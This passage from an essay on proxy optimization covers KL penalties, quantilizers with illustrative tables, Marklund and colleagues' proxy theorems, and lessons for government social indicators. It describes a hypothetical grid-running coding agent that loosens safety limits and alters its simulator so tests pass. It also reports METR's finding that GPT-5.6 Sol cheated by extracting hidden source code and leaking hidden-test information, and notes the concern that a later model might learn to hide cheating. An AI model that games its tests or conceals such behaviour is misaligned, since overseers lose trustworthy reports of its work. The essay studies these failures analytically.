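Developers of language models more often limit pressure with a KL penalty, so that reinforcement learning maximizes the average score minus a multiple of the divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping early. With or without a penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the chatbot had diverged from its starting point, though they warn that other training settings might give a different result. How well such a penalty works depends on where it stops the chatbot, and they could identify the best stopping point only because they had the gold score.

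A KL limit can also allow rare, harmful options to be picked, because making a very rare option fairly likely takes little divergence. In the invented pool of policies, one in 10,000 is coercive, with an indicator value of 8 and a freedom value of −3. Best-of-10 moves 1.40 nats from a random choice, picks the coercive policy about once in 1,000 times and has an expected *G* of 1.08. If a government instead raised the indicator as much as possible within the same 1.40 nats, it would pick the coercive policy about 9 per cent of the time, and expected *G* would drop to 0.63.

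Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, limits how strongly a proxy is optimized. It ranks the options someone might ordinarily choose, using their proxy values, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. With *q* = 0.01, an option that ordinarily had a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen now has at most a one in 100 chance.

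All the coercive policies are in the top fraction because they have the highest scores. At *q* = 0.01, they are 1 per cent of that group, and the ordinary policies in it have an average *G* of 1.89. The expected *G* is therefore 0.99 × 1.89 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.84.

| Top fraction *q* | Share of coercive policies in it | Expected *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.84 |
| 0.0025 | 4% | 2.00 |
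| 0.001 | 10% | 1.86 |
| 0.0002 | 50% | −0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −3.00 |

*Illustrative figures for the invented pool of policies.*

The fraction *q* has to stay well above the frequency of harmful options. Here the best value is about 25 times that frequency, and expected *G* turns negative when *q* is only twice that frequency. Someone who doesn't know how common harmful options are should choose a larger *q*, since going from 0.0025 to 0.01 lowers expected *G* by only 0.16.

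A quantilizer still relies on ordinary options being mostly harmless. If a third of them were coercive and scored highest, a quantilizer that sampled from the top third or less would always choose a coercive one.

### A poor proxy and a constrained agent

Marklund and colleagues' 2026 result, that an unconstrained agent brings catastrophe where a constrained one can do some good, rests on two separate theorems. The catastrophe theorem gives the least information about the true goal that a fixed proxy must contain to be safe:

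information ≥ (1 ÷ *p*) × D,

where *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried (for the outcome where that chance is highest), and D measures how far safe performance is above what an agent achieves by optimizing an unrelated goal. A proxy has to rank many good outcomes correctly because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

The size of this requirement depends on the inputs. If outcomes have a maximum value of 1, safety requires 0.5, and an agent with an unrelated goal achieves about 0.01, then *D* is 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical photograph contains. Marklund and colleagues reach impractical amounts because they think describing even one safe real-world outcome might take terabytes and *p* might be one in a billion.

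They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is rarely true, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike the next. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. They argue that the requirement would still be huge, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem covers only a proxy that the designer fixes in advance, and they suggest continually updating the proxy as a possible solution.

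The more hopeful theorem concerns an agent that starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the world or the goal, with a KL penalty for moving away from them. If some of those policies might be better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is *some* proxy containing no more than that amount, and *some* level of optimization pressure, at which the agent does better than its starting point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given poor proxy will help, and it gives no method for finding the right level of pressure.

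They illustrate the danger with an imagined coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Altering the simulator is metric manipulation by the agent, which Gao and colleagues thought their models couldn't manage.

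### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Some current models can do this. In June 2026 the research group METR (2026) reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, not the time the model runs.

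METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

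| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three are based on the same model behaviour. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it isn't a neutral choice.

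This is good evidence that a capable model can manipulate its own indicator, but METR tested a finished model and didn't vary its training, so the result doesn't show how much optimization pressure that takes. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to cheat much less, since that model might only have learned to hide its cheating. In that case, a fall in detected cheating would be a misleading indicator of honesty.

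### What carries over to social indicators

The mechanism in the school example should apply wherever people must divide a fixed amount of time or money. A ministry can often tell when a timetable or budget is full, even if it can't measure freedom.

The stopping rule would be risky if generalized to stopping whenever gains in the indicator become small, because a sudden, unusually large gain can be a worse sign than a small one. In the invented pool of policies, the indicator made its largest jump just as *G* collapsed.

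The fitted curves don't transfer to health, employment or education indicators, because their coefficients describe particular reward models. Calculating a divergence in nats also requires known probabilities for all the options, which a government doesn't have. Gao and colleagues could generate 60,000 answers and discard all but one without affecting anybody, whereas a government that tries out a job scheme to see how it scores changes the lives of the people in it.

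A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring options, such as the top 1 per cent. A ministry with a dozen proposals has too few for that, and voters might object to a minister who chose policies at random. The reasoning is still useful, because a policy that many governments have used for years is less likely to hide a rare disaster than the best-scoring of thousands of untried variants. But ordinary government practice is a safe starting point only if it respects people's freedom. For example, a Soviet official who stayed close to ordinary practice in 1961 would have kept prosecuting people for idleness.

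The easiest practice to copy is METR's publication of its result under several scoring rules. Education officials could report completion rates with and without equivalency certificates, and employment offices could report placements on the last day of training as well as on the day they closed the case. When the figures differ widely, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers know that much of the result depends on the choice of what to count.
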